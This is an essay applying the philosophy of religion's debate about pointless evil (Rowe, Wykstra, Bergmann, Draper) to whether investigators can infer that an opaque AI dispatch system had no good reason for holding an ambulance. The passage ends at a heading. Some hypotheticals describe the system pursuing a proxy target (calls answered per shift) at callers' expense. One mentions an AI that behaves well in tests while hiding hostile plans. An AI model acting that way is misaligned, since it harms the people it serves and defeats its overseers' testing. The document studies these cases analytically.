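# Inferring that an AI system had no good reason for a harmful action nobody can explain

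## The question and the concepts behind it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something that looks harmful, operators, engineers and outside investigators sometimes look for a good reason and find none. May they then conclude that there was no good reason, or should they leave the matter open? This is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, and the answer affects what a city, a court or a company should do after an accident. Much of the reasoning about it comes from the philosophy of religion, where people have long asked the same question about suffering that seems to serve no purpose.

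In an invented case, a city lets an AI system dispatch its ambulances. One night a caller reports chest pain. The system holds a free ambulance at its station four minutes away, and the caller dies before another vehicle arrives. The logs contain the call, the position of every ambulance, the instruction to hold and a great many intermediate numbers, but nobody who reads them can find a reason for the instruction.

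Several things may be true of that night:

- A good reason existed and moved the system. It had picked up early signs of a fire in a crowded building nearby, and it kept the ambulance free for the casualties.
- A good reason existed but played no part. The ambulance's brakes were about to fail and it would have crashed on the way, but the system held it because of a rota error that listed the crew as off duty.
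- No good reason existed. There was only the rota error, and the ambulance would have reached the caller in time.
- The system pursued a bad aim. It had learned in training to maximise the number of calls answered per shift. A cardiac case occupies a crew for a long time, so it saved the ambulance for quicker jobs.

These possibilities can overlap. An ambulance that the system was saving for quicker jobs might also have had failing brakes, in which case a bad aim led to an acceptable decision. The claim that the system "had no good reason" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that nothing justified holding the ambulance back, or that no such justification influenced the system's decision.

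### Justifying reasons, motivating reasons and causes

Philosophers distinguish justifying reasons from motivating reasons. A justifying reason makes an action right or acceptable, whether or not the agent acted on it. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent did act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the ministers may have voted for it wholly or partly because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

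The ambulance system had a reason, in the sense used here, if some consideration, such as the signs of a fire, figured in its computation and steered the result. It does not need to have motives as people do.

A consideration can favour an action without making it right. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass somebody is a reason not to. Philosophers call such reasons "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent". There is nearly always a pro tanto reason to hold an ambulance back, since doing so keeps a vehicle available for the next call. Investigators could probably identify that reason quickly, but they cannot find one strong enough to outweigh the needs of a person with chest pain four minutes away. The question is worth asking only if "a good reason" means one that strong.

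Philosophers also disagree about whether justification depends on what the agent knew. Suppose a faulty sensor reported a fire when there was none. Those whom the encyclopedia calls objectivists look only at the facts, so for them nothing justified the hold. Perspectivists think the reasons an agent has depend partly on its information. They give the example of a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. They say he has a reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes. On their view, the false fire report could justify the hold, but failing brakes that no sensor had registered could not. The dispute affects where investigators should look, because an objectivist needs to know what was happening in the city, while a perspectivist needs to know what data the system had.

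Some explanations of an action cite no consideration in its favour. If a fault in a memory chip changed one digit and so turned "send" into "hold", the fault was a mere cause. It explains the decision completely, but the system had no motivating reason for that decision.

Even an explanation that cites an agent's beliefs can fail to show that the action was justified. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. The belief explains the killing, but she has been faithful, and nothing justifies it. A full causal account of the ambulance decision would have the same limit. If the engineers traced every calculation from the emergency call to the instruction, and showed which inputs would have changed the outcome, they would know how the hold came about. To know whether it was right, they would still have to find out whether there was a fire, and decide how to weigh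 one likely death against several possible ones. The calculations may well show where to start. For example, if the decision depended on readings from smoke detectors, somebody should check the building.

### Opacity

A system is opaque to an observer who cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. Most discussion of the idea starts from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys's definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is "epistemically opaque" to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing whether the output is sound. It is "essentially" opaque to that agent if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to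 reproduce or understand in practice.

The definition mentions an agent, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. An older dispatch program might have a few hundred written rules, such as "send the nearest free vehicle unless the district would then have none". The dead caller's family could not understand the code, but a programmer could find, in an afternoon, the rule that held the ambulance back. A neural network is harder to understand. It consists of layers of simple calculations, and training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern them. Its engineers can print out every number and still be unable to say why the ambulance stayed where it was. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce particular outputs. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys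 opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, writes that neither users nor engineers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can survey the steps to an output as it happens, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards.

"Nobody can explain it" may mean that no layperson can, that no available expert can, or that no human could. The bewilderment of the caller's family is very little evidence about whether the hold had a good reason. The engineers' bewilderment is better evidence, at least if engineers can usually explain such cases. If no human could follow the system, it is unclear what anyone's bewilderment shows.

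In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) points out that Humphreys's definition does not say what the relevant elements are. If a whole run of the program counts as one element, people can know it easily enough, but if every addition counts, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits the ambulance case better, since the family and the engineers want to know why the system held the vehicle rather than see a list of its calculations.

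It also allows the difficulty to have more than one source. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, argues that the trouble with machine learning is partly opacity in Humphreys's sense and partly that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of what their models do. Further research might provide those descriptions. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the limits of observers at all. If so, better training for engineers could not remove it.

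A system is opaque when people can't follow how it reached a decision, but they may still see something that would justify the decision. If a fire breaks out next door ten minutes after the call, and the held ambulance takes four people to hospital, the city has a possible good reason for the decision even if nobody has followed the computation. The difficult cases are those in which people can neither follow the computation nor find any fact about the situation that would make the decision right.

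### Belief, disbelief and suspended judgement

An investigator who asks whether there was a good reason for the hold may believe that there was, or disbelieve it, which amounts to believing that there was none. The epistemologist Jane Friedman describes a third option, suspended judgement, which corresponds to answering "maybe" or "I can't say". To suspend judgement is to consider a question and neither believe nor disbelieve the answer. Somebody who has never heard of the ambulance has no belief about it either, but is not suspending judgement, because they have not considered the question.

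With three attitudes available, lacking grounds to believe in a good reason is different from having grounds to believe that there was none. The no-reason-seen inference moves from the first to the second, from "we can find no good reason for this" to "there probably is none". Philosophers call it a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect too small to see. Most of the debate is about when, if ever, the inference is sound. The three attitudes are also rather coarse, since an investigator can be 70 per cent confident that there was no good reason and may be unsure whether that counts as believing it.

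Suppose a mechanic's report on the ambulance's brakes is due on Thursday. It seems sensible to wait for it before making up one's mind. But on the traditional view in epistemology, whether to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment depends only on the strength of one's present position, and a report that has not arrived adds nothing to that. Matthew McGrath's *Being neutral* (2021) discusses such cases as a challenge to this view. This matters to the city because "we have not decided yet" and "the evidence does not settle it" can call for different public statements.

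What to believe is a separate question from what to do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, writing about ancient and Chinese scepticism, suggests that suspending judgement is compatible with action, perhaps even with highly skilled action. Schliesser quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures, on how investigators treat air crashes. If they are wholly unable to rule out some factor as the cause, that alone can be enough to warrant a safeguard against it, even if they do not believe it caused the crash.

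The city could reason in the same way and give human dispatchers a veto over every hold, even if nobody on its staff has a settled opinion about that night's hold. Officials might also be sure that the system had no good reason for the hold and still leave it running, because more people would die with the only available replacement.

### The origin of the debate and the four views

The modern form of the argument goes back to a 1979 paper by the philosopher William Rowe. Rowe (2006) recalls in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* that it centred on a fawn that is horribly burned in a fire started by lightning and suffers for five days before it dies. Rowe argued that since no good seems to require such suffering, probably none does, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Wykstra (1984) replied in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments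 from suffering* that failing to see a justifying good is evidence against one only if we could expect to see it. His reply revived skeptical theism, the view that human limits prevent us from inferring that God has no good reason for permitting an evil.

An opaque and capable AI raises a question of the same form. The AI causes harm, it may have considered things its observers missed, and they search for a justification without finding one. The possible reasons are also similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, the debate has mostly concerned evils that might have to be permitted to achieve a greater good or prevent something worse. Holding back an ambulance for a coming fire would be an example.

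The analogy has limits. God, in this debate, is by definition all-knowing and perfectly good, so if nothing could justify the fawn's suffering, there is no such God. People accept that the dispatch system exists but doubt its competence and aims, and a bad aim is one of the explanations they have to consider.

Danaher had already compared the two subjects in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, but he discusses the worry that an AI which behaves well in tests may be hiding hostile plans. The doubtful inference in his case is from conduct that seems harmless to harmless aims, whereas in the ambulance case it is from a harm that seems pointless to one that is.

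There are four competing views of such a case. On the first view, if a careful search turns up no good reason for the hold, there probably was none. On the second, people should suspend judgement, because they have no grounds to expect that they would recognise such a reason. On the third, the system deserves the benefit of the doubt if its decisions have reliably turned out well, including some that puzzled people at the time. On the fourth, the hold counts as unjustified until the people who run the system produce a good reason for it, even if one exists.

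## The view that unexplained harm shows the lack of a good reason

People often conclude that a thing is absent because they do not see it, and they are usually right. For this inference to work, Wykstra requires that the thing be something one could expect to see. Rowe recalls that Wykstra used the example of a garage, where a glance rules out a dog but not fleas. The second view relies on this requirement, the access condition.

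Searching hard for a good reason and finding none is not enough to show that there was none. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor drops a needle on the floor, inspects it and announces that it is free of bacteria. However long the doctor looks, the announcement is unjustified, because bacteria are too small to see.

People who hold the first view think that a good reason for a serious harm would be easy to notice. A reason strong enough to justify leaving a person with chest pain to wait would have to be something big, such as a fire or a patient in greater danger, and big things leave traces. If investigators check the fire service's log, the hospital admissions and the ambulance's maintenance file for that night and find nothing, they have looked where such a reason would normally turn up. The search is less likely to reveal a danger that never caused any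 harm, such as a smouldering cable that went out by itself.

### Rowe's argument

Rowe's argument about the fawn has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Probably there are pointless evils, such as the fawn's suffering.
2. If God exists, there are no pointless evils.
3. So probably God does not exist.

Rowe calls an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or having to permit something equally bad or worse. Most people on both sides accept the second premise, so the dispute is about the first.

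Rowe defends it by looking at the goods that might have required the suffering. Fawns do not have free will, so the suffering cannot be necessary for a fawn's freedom. Nor does it improve the fawn's character. Eternal life with God, which may be the greatest good, does not appear to depend on an animal burning. To justify what happened, a good would also have to require five days of suffering rather than four, or one, or an instant death.

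The point about the five days also applies well to the ambulance. Some purpose might explain a short delay, but it would also have to explain why the system held that vehicle for so long and sent nothing from the next district. Many reasons that could justify some harm would not justify all the harm that occurred.

The no-reason-seen inference moves from the premise that nobody can find a good that would justify the fawn's suffering to the conclusion that there probably is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rowe's early work and the replies to it treat this step in two ways. On one reading, people look carefully at the case and it simply seems to them that nothing could justify the suffering. On the other, they generalise from the goods they have examined to all goods.

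Rowe accepted that someone with stronger independent grounds for believing in God could agree that the fawn's suffering counts against God's existence and still reasonably believe that an unknown good justified the suffering.

The argument also depends on how much is unexplained. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, separates inscrutable evils, for which people can see no justification, from gratuitous evils, which have none. If people could explain every evil except the fawn's suffering, Wielenberg writes, they could reasonably suppose that God had a good reason for that one too. Similarly, if the city had examined a thousand holds and found all but one sensible, the remaining hold would be weak evidence that the system lacked a good reason, but thirty puzzling holds, each followed by a death, would be much harder to dismiss.

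Some skeptical theists deny that each new case adds to the evidence. They offer sunrises as a comparison. A sunrise counts against the theory that the Earth orbits the sun while always keeping the same face towards it, but no number of sunrises counts against the theory that the Earth also spins. Similarly, the first few puzzling holds may refute the idea that the system's good reasons are usually easy to see, but the thirtieth doesn't count against the idea that they are usually hidden. This is a fair point about evidence in general, but it supports the dispatch system's defense only if hidden reasons were credible to begin with, and a city can usually find out afterwards whether an ambulance was needed elsewhere.

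### From known goods to all goods

The second reading treats Rowe's step as an ordinary induction from the claim that no good that we know of would justify permitting this evil to the claim that no good at all would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a gardener who plants many varieties of hot pepper, finds that none ever flowers in early spring, and concludes that no hot pepper does.

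To some readers this looks like an argument from ignorance, like concluding that there is no life on other planets because nobody has found any. In a dialogue by Wykstra and the philosopher Bruce Russell, published on the website Internet Infidels, the atheist character answers that she is arguing from what people know, which is that none of the many goods they know of would justify a particular murder. She generalises from those goods as people generalise about copper from the copper they have come across.

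This version depends on whether the known goods are a fair sample of all goods, rather than on whether a hidden good would be visible. A gardener who had grown only habaneros, for example, could say little about peppers in general. Whether people have a fair sample of goods is one of the main disputes between the first view and the second.

In the ambulance case, the argument starts from the reasons dispatchers know for holding a vehicle: a worse emergency, an unsafe ambulance, an exhausted crew, a district with no other cover. None of them justified this hold, so probably nothing did. The city can check the sample, which is hardly possible in the religious case. It can collect earlier holds that baffled everyone at first and count how many turned out to have a good reason of a kind no dispatcher had thought of. If there were none in several hundred cases, the generalisation would look sound.

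The argument has a gap even if the list of goods is complete, because a familiar good might justify an evil through a connection that nobody has noticed. Similarly, a chess novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win but cannot see how a particular move helps. This gap is probably the more serious worry about the ambulance. Everyone knows that the point of holding it at the station would be to save lives or prevent injuries, but they may have missed some chain of events by which holding it there would do so.

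### How things seem

Some philosophers defend the first view without inferring anything from a failed search. They start from the idea that people may trust appearances until they have grounds for doubt. Under Richard Swinburne's principle of credulity, a person has good grounds for believing something if it seems to them to be so. Michael Huemer defends a similar principle, phenomenal conservatism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* defines it as the view that if a claim seems true to somebody, they have at least some justification for believing it, in the absence of defeaters.

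"Seems" covers memory and intuition as well as the senses. It differs from "believes", since a stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. A defeater is a reason for doubt. Feeling the stick and finding it straight is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the appearance is false. Learning that a red-looking object is under red lights is an undercutting defeater, because the object may still be red but its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is.

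Huemer argues that people cannot coherently reject the principle. He says that any belief with a serious claim to be justified rests on how things seem, so if appearances justify nothing, then no belief is justified, including the belief that appearances justify nothing. Critics answer that this shows at most that some appearances justify beliefs. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that the strong version of the theory, on which all justified beliefs ultimately rest on appearances, is false, and recommends a weaker one. The argument about unexplained harm probably works with the weaker version too, because it needs only this kind of appearance to provide some justification.

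Trent Dougherty applied these ideas to evil in *Further Epistemological Considerations Concerning Skeptical Theism* (2011). Some evils immediately seem unjustifiable to people who have not worked through a list of goods that might justify them. Dougherty relies on the modest principle that if something seems true to a person, that person has a pro tanto reason to believe it. A person to whom an evil seems unjustifiable therefore has some reason to think it pointless.

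The skeptical theist Michael Bergmann questions whether unexplained harm really seems to lack a good reason, at least to people who have thought carefully about human limits. Failing to think of a reason is different from having the impression that there is none. A person looking at a closed box, for example, has no impression of whether it is empty. An engineer looking at the ambulance system's intermediate numbers may be in the same position. But a dispatcher with twenty years' experience who looks at the state of the city that night and feels sure that nothing could have warranted a hold does have the impression that there was no good reason.

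The more common reply is that people do have this impression, but human limits undercut it, as the red lights undercut the look of the object. Matheson's *Epistemological Considerations Concerning Skeptical Theism* (2011) develops an account of defeaters meant to reconcile common-sense epistemology with skeptical theism. On this account, if people have good enough grounds for thinking that they cannot judge God's reasons, their impression no longer gives them any support, however strong it was.

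Dougherty answers that people are rarely certain of an undercutting defeater, and that a doubtful one does not remove all the support. If an impression has a 70 per cent chance of being worthless, it has a 30 per cent chance of not being worthless, and a reasonable person has to allow for both. Dougherty calculates a 59 per cent probability that pointless evils exist, using illustrative figures taken largely from Matheson.

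He compares the mistake to a familiar error about lie detectors. In the example, one worker in ten steals, a worker picked at random denies stealing, and a lie detector that is right 80 per cent of the time indicates that she is lying. Many people conclude that they should no longer believe her, because they focus on the striking test result and overlook the fact that nine workers in ten don't steal. The odds are still better than two to one that she is innocent.

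Dougherty is right that partial doubt still leaves some support. But his example starts from even odds and ends at 59 per cent, so the impression raises the probability by only nine percentage points. He calls his position moderate and thinks that humility about human understanding should weaken the argument from evil without cancelling it.

Others think Dougherty has misunderstood what the defeater does. Rutledge (2017), in *Commonsense, skeptical theism, and different sorts of closure of inquiry defeat*, argues that human limits can make it unreasonable to close the inquiry, and so can defeat the belief in pointless evils even when the evidence for it is strong. Hendricks, in *How to Be a Skeptical Theist and a Commonsense Epistemologist*, argues that at least one popular form of skeptical theism is compatible with common-sense epistemology. An ambulance investigator who follows Rutledge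 could think it somewhat likely that the hold had no good reason and still refuse to close the case.

In the ambulance case, the common-sense argument begins with the experienced dispatcher's impression. The most obvious reason to doubt that impression would be that the system had information the dispatcher lacked, which investigators can check. If the system had readings from smoke detectors across the city, the dispatcher should be much less confident. If it worked from the same screens as the dispatcher, a major reason for doubt is gone, though the system might still have combined the information in a way no person would.

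How the impression arose also matters. One objection to such principles is that they can give some justification to a belief formed carelessly or by an unreliable method. The dead caller's family may find it overwhelmingly obvious that nothing could excuse the hold, but grief would make it seem so whether or not the system had a good reason.

### Draper's comparison

The philosopher Paul Draper's argument from evil asks which of two hypotheses better predicts what people observe, and does not depend on anyone's failure to find a reason. The hypotheses are theism and the hypothesis of indifference, roughly that no supernatural being shaped the lives of sentient creatures out of either kindness or malice. The idea goes back to David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, in which the character Philo surveys the great number of living things, their destructiveness and their failure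 to find happiness.

Draper's evidence is the pattern of pain and pleasure. Both have a biological role, since they help animals to survive and reproduce. If nothing behind nature cares about animals, one would expect pain to follow biology and to take no account of whether it serves any moral purpose. A burned fawn would go on hurting long after the pain could help it to escape. Draper argues that this pattern is much more likely on indifference than on theism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a broadly Humean version of the argument:

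1. The distribution of suffering is more to be expected if naturalism, the view that there is nothing beyond nature, is true than if theism is.
2. Naturalism is at least about as simple a theory as theism.
3. So naturalism explains the suffering better, and the suffering is evidence for it over theism.

Bergmann objects to the first step because the comparison requires an estimate of how likely this suffering would be if God existed, and he thinks human limits prevent anyone from making one. The encyclopedia gives a version meant to avoid this problem. In that version, indifference is known to predict a world that looks indifferent, nobody knows whether theism does, and the two start out equally probable, so the evidence favours indifference. This is doubtful, because theism might predict such a world just as strongly for all anyone knows, and then the evidence would favour neither side.

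Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, goes through Draper's arguments one by one and maintains that they do not succeed. Alvin Plantinga replies that a theist could grant that indifference explains the facts better and still rationally believe in God because of religious experience. Silver (2002) argues that this defence fails.

In the ambulance case, one hypothesis is that the system holds vehicles back to save lives. The other is that it is indifferent to whether callers survive and maximises the number of calls answered per shift. If it were saving lives, it would tend to hold vehicles before large fires, or when a district was about to lose its last ambulance. If it were maximising calls answered, it would hold them when the waiting call was likely to take a long time, whatever else was happening in the city.

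Suppose the city finds forty unexplained holds in a year. In thirty-four of them, the waiting patient had a condition that usually occupies a crew for hours, and no larger emergency followed any of the forty. A system with the wrong target would produce this pattern, which would be surprising from a system that was saving lives. Investigators can reach this conclusion without deciding whether they would have recognised a hidden reason for any single hold.

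Bergmann's objection is weaker here. The city bought the system for a stated purpose and has run ambulances for decades, so it has a fair idea of what good dispatching looks like. It could still be wrong, because a very capable system might have learned that a second vehicle nearly always reaches heart patients in time, and might hold the first one back for patients without a backup. But the city can test that explanation by checking how often the second vehicle arrived in time.

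A pattern like this is evidence about what motivates the system. It does not directly show that a particular hold was unjustified, since the ambulance might have had failing brakes that the system had not detected. But if the system is indifferent to callers, its holds will be justified only by coincidence, and probably rarely.

Draper's argument gains the most when the agent is a trained system. In the religious debate, the alternative to a hidden good reason is that there is no God, and people disagree deeply about how likely that was to begin with. With a dispatch system, the alternatives are ordinary. The data may have contained errors, the target may have been easy to measure but different from what the designers wanted, or the system may have given no weight to something the target left out. Investigators can test each of these specific hypotheses against the logs. These alternatives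 also help Rowe's argument, because they are plausible rivals to a hidden good reason, and the induction from known reasons is stronger if the city can check its sample. The appeal to how things seem gains less, since few people have had much chance to find out whether their impressions of an opaque system are reliable.

In one respect, Rowe's argument is weaker against a machine than against God. An all-powerful God could put out the fire and also save the caller, so very few goods could excuse letting the caller die. A dispatch system has a limited number of ambulances and must regularly make somebody wait, so a coming fire might be a good reason for it to make the caller wait.

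## The view that observers should suspend judgement

The system might have had a good reason to hold the ambulance, such as a danger that it foresaw but that never came about, and investigators might find no trace of it. People who hold the second view think that possibilities like this stop the city from concluding that the system had no good reason, but they do not conclude that it had one either. They say that failing to find a reason is only weak evidence that there was none, unless the search would probably have found a reason if there had been one.

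Historians reason in the same way. Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, describe how someone asked the New Testament scholar F. F. Bruce whether contemporary documents outside the New Testament confirm that Jesus lived. Bruce replied by asking which writers in the fifty years after Jesus's death one would expect to mention him. He argued that one should expect to find little such evidence. If he was right, its absence is a poor argument that Jesus never existed.

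### The access condition

Wykstra called the access condition CORNEA, for "Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access", and first stated it in 1984 as a rule about appearances. A person may say, based on what they have observed, that something appears to be so only if they can reasonably believe that their observations would probably have been noticeably different if it were not so. That belief must take into account their abilities and how they have used them.

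The doctor with the dropped needle looks carefully and sees no viruses, says that there appear to be none, and then concludes that there probably are none. Anyone about to receive the injection would reject the conclusion, but Wykstra and Perrine think he already makes a mistake when he says that there appear to be none, because a contaminated needle would look the same.

To meet the condition, the ambulance investigators need grounds for believing that their search would probably have found any reason that justified the hold. They have such grounds for a fire that injured people, since it would be on record, but not for a gas leak that a caretaker fixed without telling anyone, since the records would look the same whether or not it happened. They also do not know which records to check for a kind of reason no dispatcher has ever thought of. To conclude that nothing at all justified the hold,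 they would have to rule out all three kinds of reason.

Whether people meet the condition also depends on how they use their abilities. An engineer who skims the logs for ten minutes may fail a condition that a month's work would have met.

Wykstra and Perrine also distinguish what a person is entitled to claim from what the evidence supports. If a search method would find nearly any justifying reason, then finding none is strong evidence that there was none. But if nobody has tested the method, the investigators have no grounds for claiming that the evidence is strong. The city could test it by inventing fifty nights, building a good reason for a hold into half of them, and counting how many of those reasons the investigators find. The test would still leave out reasons that its designers could not imagine.

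Rowe tended to accept the condition and argued that his own reasoning met it. On that approach, the first two views disagree mainly about how visible a justifying reason would be. Other critics reject the condition.

### Whether the condition asks too much

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swinburne objects that the condition leads to an infinite regress. Suppose investigators believe there was no good reason because their search found none. The condition requires them to reasonably believe that a good reason would have changed the result. If they believe that because the method worked in earlier inquiries, they must also reasonably believe that those inquiries would have gone differently if the method were bad, and so on without end. It would seem to follow that nobody can reasonably conclude anything from a search.

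The philosopher Justin McBrayer objects that the condition would rule out ordinary induction. Merlussi and Miranda, in *What’s wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, quote his example of a son, Patrick, who almost always naps from two until four. At three o'clock McBrayer concludes that Patrick is asleep. If Patrick were awake today, perhaps because of a spicy lunch, McBrayer's evidence about past naps would be the same. The evidence therefore seems to fail the condition, although it is plainly good evidence.

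The objection would also apply to the city. Its engineers might trace two hundred earlier puzzling holds to errors in the data and conclude that the latest hold was also an error. But the two hundred reports would be the same even if the latest hold were the one exception.

Wykstra and Perrine reply by clarifying the condition in two ways. They restrict it to "levering evidence", which is evidence strong enough by itself to move somebody from suspended judgement to belief. They also read it as a statement about probability. Where H is a hypothesis and E is the new evidence, E can be levering evidence for H only if

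P(E | not-H) < 0.5

The evidence, E, must be less than 50 per cent likely if the hypothesis, H, is false. In the ambulance case, H is that nothing justified the hold, and E is that the search found no good reason for it. So if there was a good reason, the search must have had a less than 50 per cent chance of missing it.

The restriction matters because much evidence supports a hypothesis without making it believable. A poker player who glimpses that the next card is red should double the probability that it is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but should still not believe that it is. Wykstra and Perrine model suspended judgement as a probability of about 0.5 and belief as 0.99 or more. They consider this standard realistic, since a colleague's single remark about having three children can move a listener from complete ignorance to belief.

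They rework another of McBrayer's examples, about a lottery, to show that induction passes the test. Holt has two raffle tickets. One is the only ticket in a church raffle, so it is certain to win, and the other is one of a million. His brother Klep, who steals but never lies about it, takes one. Holt does not know which, so he thinks his remaining ticket is about equally likely to win or lose. Klep then confesses to taking the sure winner, and Holt rightly becomes almost certain that his remaining ticket will lose.

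McBrayer would consider the nearest alternative in which Holt's ticket wins, where he gets lucky in the large raffle. Klep's confession would be the same there, so it appears to fail the condition. Wykstra and Perrine instead ask how likely the confession was, before Holt heard it, supposing he held a winning ticket. That ticket would almost certainly be from the church raffle, and Klep would then have confessed to stealing the other one. Klep's actual confession was therefore very unlikely if Holt held a winning ticket, so it passes the condition.

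The engineers' two hundred reports can meet the repaired condition in the same way. Before anyone reads them, learning that the latest hold was justified would make it more likely that the system often has hidden good reasons. Someone who began with an open mind about how often it does would then find two hundred errors in a row very surprising. So people who accept the repaired condition can still learn from a system's record, and the second view does not require them to treat every puzzling act as if it were the first.

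The restriction to levering evidence may also stop the regress, since it exempts beliefs that did not begin in doubt. For example, the investigators probably never doubted that the fire service keeps a log. The exemption is less clearly helpful for a new search method, because people usually doubt a new method before they trust it.

Merlussi and Miranda find a gap in the reply. If the probability version of the condition implied the version about what would have happened, McBrayer's objection might apply to both. Perrine defends the probability version in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, and Merlussi and Miranda discuss a case he uses to separate the two. Moe draws one ball from an urn that holds a crimson, a scarlet, a cream and a blue ball. If the ball is not the crimson one, the chance that it is red is only one in three. Yet it seems false that Moe would not have drawn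 a red ball if he had not drawn the crimson one, because he might have drawn the scarlet. Merlussi and Miranda answer that this statement is neither true nor false on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of such statements, so the case does not show that the probability version can be true while the other is false.

The question of what makes a claim about unrealised events true probably matters little to an accident inquiry. The calculation about Holt's tickets uses only probabilities, and investigators can adopt the probability version without settling that question.

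### What a failed search still shows

Even an inquiry that fails the repaired condition can provide some evidence that there was no good reason. Suppose that investigators start with even odds, have a 40 per cent chance of finding a good reason if there is one, and never mistake a bad reason for a good one. Among two hundred such nights, a hundred have a good reason, and the investigators miss it on sixty of them. The other hundred have no good reason, so the investigators never find one. Of the 160 searches that find no good reason, 100, or 62.5 per cent, are from nights when there was none.

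The search failed the condition because it would miss a good reason more often than not, but finding nothing still raised the probability that there was no good reason from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Wykstra's 1984 paper claimed that Rowe's evidence was not even weak evidence for atheism. Wykstra later accepted that this went too far, as he and Perrine report.

Even when the condition is met, an empty search can be weak evidence. Suppose the odds that the system had a good reason are even, and the search had a 60 per cent chance of finding such a reason if one existed. Finding nothing would then raise the probability that there was no good reason to about 71 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a search that finds about 99 in every 100 good reasons.

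Much therefore depends on how confident someone must be to count as believing something. Perrine counts any probability between 0.01 and 0.99 as suspended belief, and uses "squarely suspended" for a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows that a fair die will probably land on a number from one to four leans towards that result but does not believe it. By this standard, an investigator who is 95 per cent sure that nothing justified the hold is still suspending judgement. Perrine concedes that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

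The second view is easy to defend if observers must be 99 per cent sure before they judge, but it may then hardly conflict with the first, whose supporters say only that there was *probably* no good reason. The two views clearly disagree when supporters of the second say that searching for a good reason and finding none should barely change investigators' estimate of whether one existed. To defend that claim, they need to show that good reasons would usually stay hidden, or that nobody can estimate how often they would.

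### Whether the known reasons are a fair sample

Bergmann supports the second view without relying on the access condition. His target is Rowe's generalisation from known goods to all goods. He holds that people have no good reason to think any of the following, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. The possible goods they know of are representative of all possible goods.
2. The possible evils they know of are representative of all possible evils.
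3. The connections they know of between possible goods and the permission of possible evils are representative of all such connections.

A connection here means that a good logically could not exist unless somebody permitted the evil. Forgiveness, for example, requires a wrong to forgive.

Bergmann says people cannot tell whether the goods they know of are a representative sample of all possible goods. He does not claim that the sample is bad. He thinks people are in about the same position as somebody who finds a box of completed questionnaires with no note of how the respondents were chosen. Unlike a pollster who has interviewed only people leaving a football match, the finder has no specific reason to think the sample is skewed, but still should not generalise from it. People did not pick the goods they know of at random, and they do not know the full range of possible goods, so they cannot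 check how the known ones relate to the rest.

Other philosophers do take a side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tooley thinks the sample is representative and James Sennett thinks it is not. Bergmann's position is easier to defend than Sennett's because it requires no evidence about undiscovered goods, and he thinks atheists should be able to accept it as readily as believers. But it supports weaker conclusions. Bergmann's theses alone don't give the city positive grounds for expecting a good reason that nobody has thought of. The city would have such grounds if ten earlier holds had turned out to have good reasons of that kind.

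Critics reply that the same caution would undermine everyday knowledge. Someone could refuse to believe that all crows are black because there might be purple crows that nobody has seen. A defender can answer that people know a lot about where crows live and have seen them in many places, so they have grounds for trusting the sample. The two sides would then disagree about whether people have comparable grounds when they judge an AI system's unexplained harmful action.

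In the ambulance case, observers probably do know the relevant goods and evils, since it would be odd to defend holding the ambulance by citing a good unknown to medicine. The thesis that observers may be missing connections between goods and evils is harder to dismiss. Only logical connections could excuse God, because he is all-powerful. A dispatch system also has to work within ordinary causes and effects, and there are far more of those to overlook.

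One argument for caution is that those effects can be very complicated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kirk Durston's example of Lady Randolph Churchill on the night she conceived Winston. If she had slept in a slightly different position, a different child would have been born, and the Second World War would probably have gone differently. Nobody could have foreseen that her sleeping position mattered.

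Holding the ambulance must also have had remote effects, and some may have been enormous. But the system could not have predicted them, so they cannot have been its motivating reason, and a perspectivist would not count them as justifying the hold. The remote effects of a human dispatcher's instructions are just as unknown, so a city that withheld judgement because of such effects could not find fault even with a drunk dispatcher. Some skeptical theists accept that nobody knows the overall value of any action, since nobody knows all its consequences.

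The more plausible hidden connections are ones that a system with a lot of data could predict and a dispatcher could not. Perhaps freezing rain at the end of a football match usually brings several broken hips within half an hour. Investigators might not think of that before the inquiry, but once somebody suggests it they can check the weather, the fixture list and the hospital's admissions.

### Infants, chess novices and card players

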